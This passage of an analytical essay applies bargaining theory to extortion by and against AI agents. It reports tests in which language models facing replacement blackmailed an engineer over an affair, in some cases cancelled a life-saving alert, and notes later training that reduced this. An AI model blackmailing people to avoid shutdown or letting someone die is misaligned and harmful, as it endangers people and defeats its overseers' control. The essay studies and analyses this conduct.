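The second step requires even more knowledge. To rewrite "I will burn $500" as an ordinary threat, the agent needs to know what harm Alice could have done for $500. The experiment's scenarios often supplied this information, as when David knew the cost of the rumours. Outside an experiment, the agent would have to estimate it. Suppose Carol has $500 but no way to hurt Bob. If his agent treats her threat to burn $500 like Alice's threat to spend $500 pressing a button that hurts him, it will pay Carol too. Anyone with some cash could then extort money from Bob.

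To avoid this, the agent has to judge what Carol could have threatened, which is a large part of her bargaining position. The researchers require this judgment in their simple prompt, where they ask the model to consider how much harm the burned money could otherwise have done. Their claim therefore holds only in a narrow sense, because the agent can leave open whether a threat is likely or justified but has to know which threat the harmless one replaces.

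Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that this correspondence may be hard to find in more complicated cases. For example, the ordinary threat might involve a third party whom the fire would not affect. Bob might also have answered hostile advertisements with favourable ones of his own, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to a fire would be.

### Blackmail by models facing replacement

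Language models can also make threats. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a test in which researchers placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and gave it access to internal emails. The emails implied that the company would soon take the model offline and replace it, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. According to Anthropic's account, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, the researchers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model attempted blackmail in 84% of trials even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values, and more often when they implied that the replacement did not.

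Anthropic then put 16 models from several developers through tests of this kind. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals*, gives the rates for five of them, and heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* adds Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Model | Developer | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% |
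| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

The models could send messages without human approval. The researchers had deliberately limited the models' options so that each had to choose between failing at its goal and doing harm. The researchers pointed out that a real workplace offers more alternatives, such as raising the matter with someone. The rates therefore show what these models did when they had few other options, and don't measure how often they would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

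In a more extreme version, the models could cancel an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life. Most were willing to do so when they faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with his. Anthropic called this setup "extremely contrived". It also tests what Schelling calls brute force rather than coercion, because a model that lets the executive die does not need his cooperation.

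Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never engaged in blackmail in this evaluation. The company now thinks that earlier models' blackmail came largely from their initial training on text, and that later training failed to discourage it. Nearly all of that later training on good behaviour consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools.

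Anthropic tried several remedies on experimental models. Training one on examples of resisting similar temptations reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about the model's values, the rate fell to 3%. Training on advice to users facing ethical dilemmas worked equally well with far less data, even though those dilemmas were much less similar to the test. In another trial, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

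These results come from the models' own developer and don't cover other developers' models. A good score on one test also may not carry over to different situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on situations like the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models did. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other failures in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

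A developer who wants a model never to make threats also faces the problem of misclassification. If Bob's agent could never attach a consequence to a demand, it could not tell a supplier that Bob will buy elsewhere unless the price comes down. The agent needs to know which consequences it may use and which ones to resist when others use them.

### Deterring or compelling the executive

Nolan describes the models as "threatened with being replaced", which is normal English. But the company attached no condition to the replacement, so the model could not have avoided it by complying. Only the model made a conditional proposal, roughly that it would reveal the affair if the executive replaced it.

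The threat is deterrence if the baseline is the model's continued operation, because the executive only has to leave things as they are, but compellence if the baseline is the scheduled replacement, because he has to change a plan already in motion. The AI sabotage proposal raises the same question about a project that is already running.

By Schelling's test of who has to move, whether a model's threat to prevent its shutdown is deterrence or compellence depends on how the shutdown is carried out. The threat deters someone who must press a key to switch the model off, but it compels him to intervene if the company's software will otherwise switch it off at five o'clock. In Anthropic's first test, an engineer was responsible for replacing the model, which favours calling the threat deterrence. But he already intended to replace it, so the model was trying to change what he was expected to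 do and preserve only what he was doing at the time.

The threat also has some of the practical features of compellence. The planned replacement sets a deadline, and the executive has little assurance that giving in will end the threats, because the model could use his secret again when the next replacement is planned. The threat's credibility is also doubtful, because exposing him after he refuses would not save the model, and the model can't send anything once it is offline. The model could solve this problem by scheduling an email in advance, which would work like Alice's timer.

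### Which definitions call it extortion

The main definitions mostly agree about this case, though some need further facts:

| Definition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Working definition | Extortion | Exposure would be pointless if the executive could not be moved |
| Expected course of events | Threat | He expects his secret to stay secret |
| Moral baseline | Threat, if the model owes him confidentiality | Exposure then leaves him worse off than its duties allow |
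| Armstrong's conditions | Extortion only if exposure costs the model something | The model faces replacement whether or not it exposes him |
| Known-refusal test | Extortion, if the model leaves known refusers alone | He would keep his secret and still replace the model |
| Critch's boundaries | Depends on what his privacy covers | The model learned of the affair from emails that it was allowed to read |

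Armstrong's conditions give an odd result here, because sending an email takes a language model almost no effort. If the model wants the company to succeed, a scandal would set back its own goal, so the conditions are met. If it cares only about staying in operation, the conditions are not met, even though it makes the same threat for a more selfish reason.

The baselines would disagree more if the emails revealed that the executive was stealing from the company, and if the model ought to report him. On a moral baseline, he has no right to the model's silence, so the model would be offering him an improper favour in return for its survival. On a baseline of the expected course of events, the model would still be threatening him if it would otherwise have said nothing, but offering him its silence if it would have reported him anyway. This is Stevens's example of a blackmailer who could report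 a crime. A developer would presumably want the model to refrain from such a bargain, whatever it is called.

The model could also tell the executive that replacing it mid-project will delay the work by three months. This is a warning if the delay would happen without the model doing anything to cause it, and a threat if the model would cause it on purpose. The executive may be unable to tell which it is.

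### Extortion among the risks from many agents

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) include coercion and extortion among the ways advanced AI agents could come into conflict. They expect some threats to target people directly, for example by using private information extracted through AI surveillance. Others would target AI systems that act for people, for example by hacking a system to limit its resources. The blackmail test resembles the first kind, while Alice's dealings with Bob's agent are closer to the second. Hammond and colleagues worry that if AI systems get better at attacking computers and defences don't keep up, such threats could become easier to make, more widespread and perhaps harder to detect. They want designers to stop AI systems from using coercive tactics and from being susceptible to them.

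For these terms they refer readers to Ellsberg and to Harrenstein and colleagues, whose formal definition of extortion also covers an ordinary sale. They define conflict more precisely, as any outcome, among agents whose interests partly differ, that could be better for one agent without being worse for another. Alice's threat leads to conflict if she presses the button, since both she and Bob would have been better off if she hadn't. If Bob pays, neither could have more without the other having less. Successful extortion is therefore not conflict in this sense, and a researcher who measured only conflict would find no problem in a group of agents that paid every demand at once.

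Hammond and colleagues connect the problem to which commitments we should allow AI agents to make. An agent can use a commitment to threaten others or to defend itself, as when a government refuses to negotiate with terrorists. A rule that allowed only defensive commitments would be easy to apply to an agent that only promises to refuse demands, but much harder to apply to one that promises to retaliate. A promise to retaliate is itself a threat, and whether it is defensive depends on who owned what before the dispute began.
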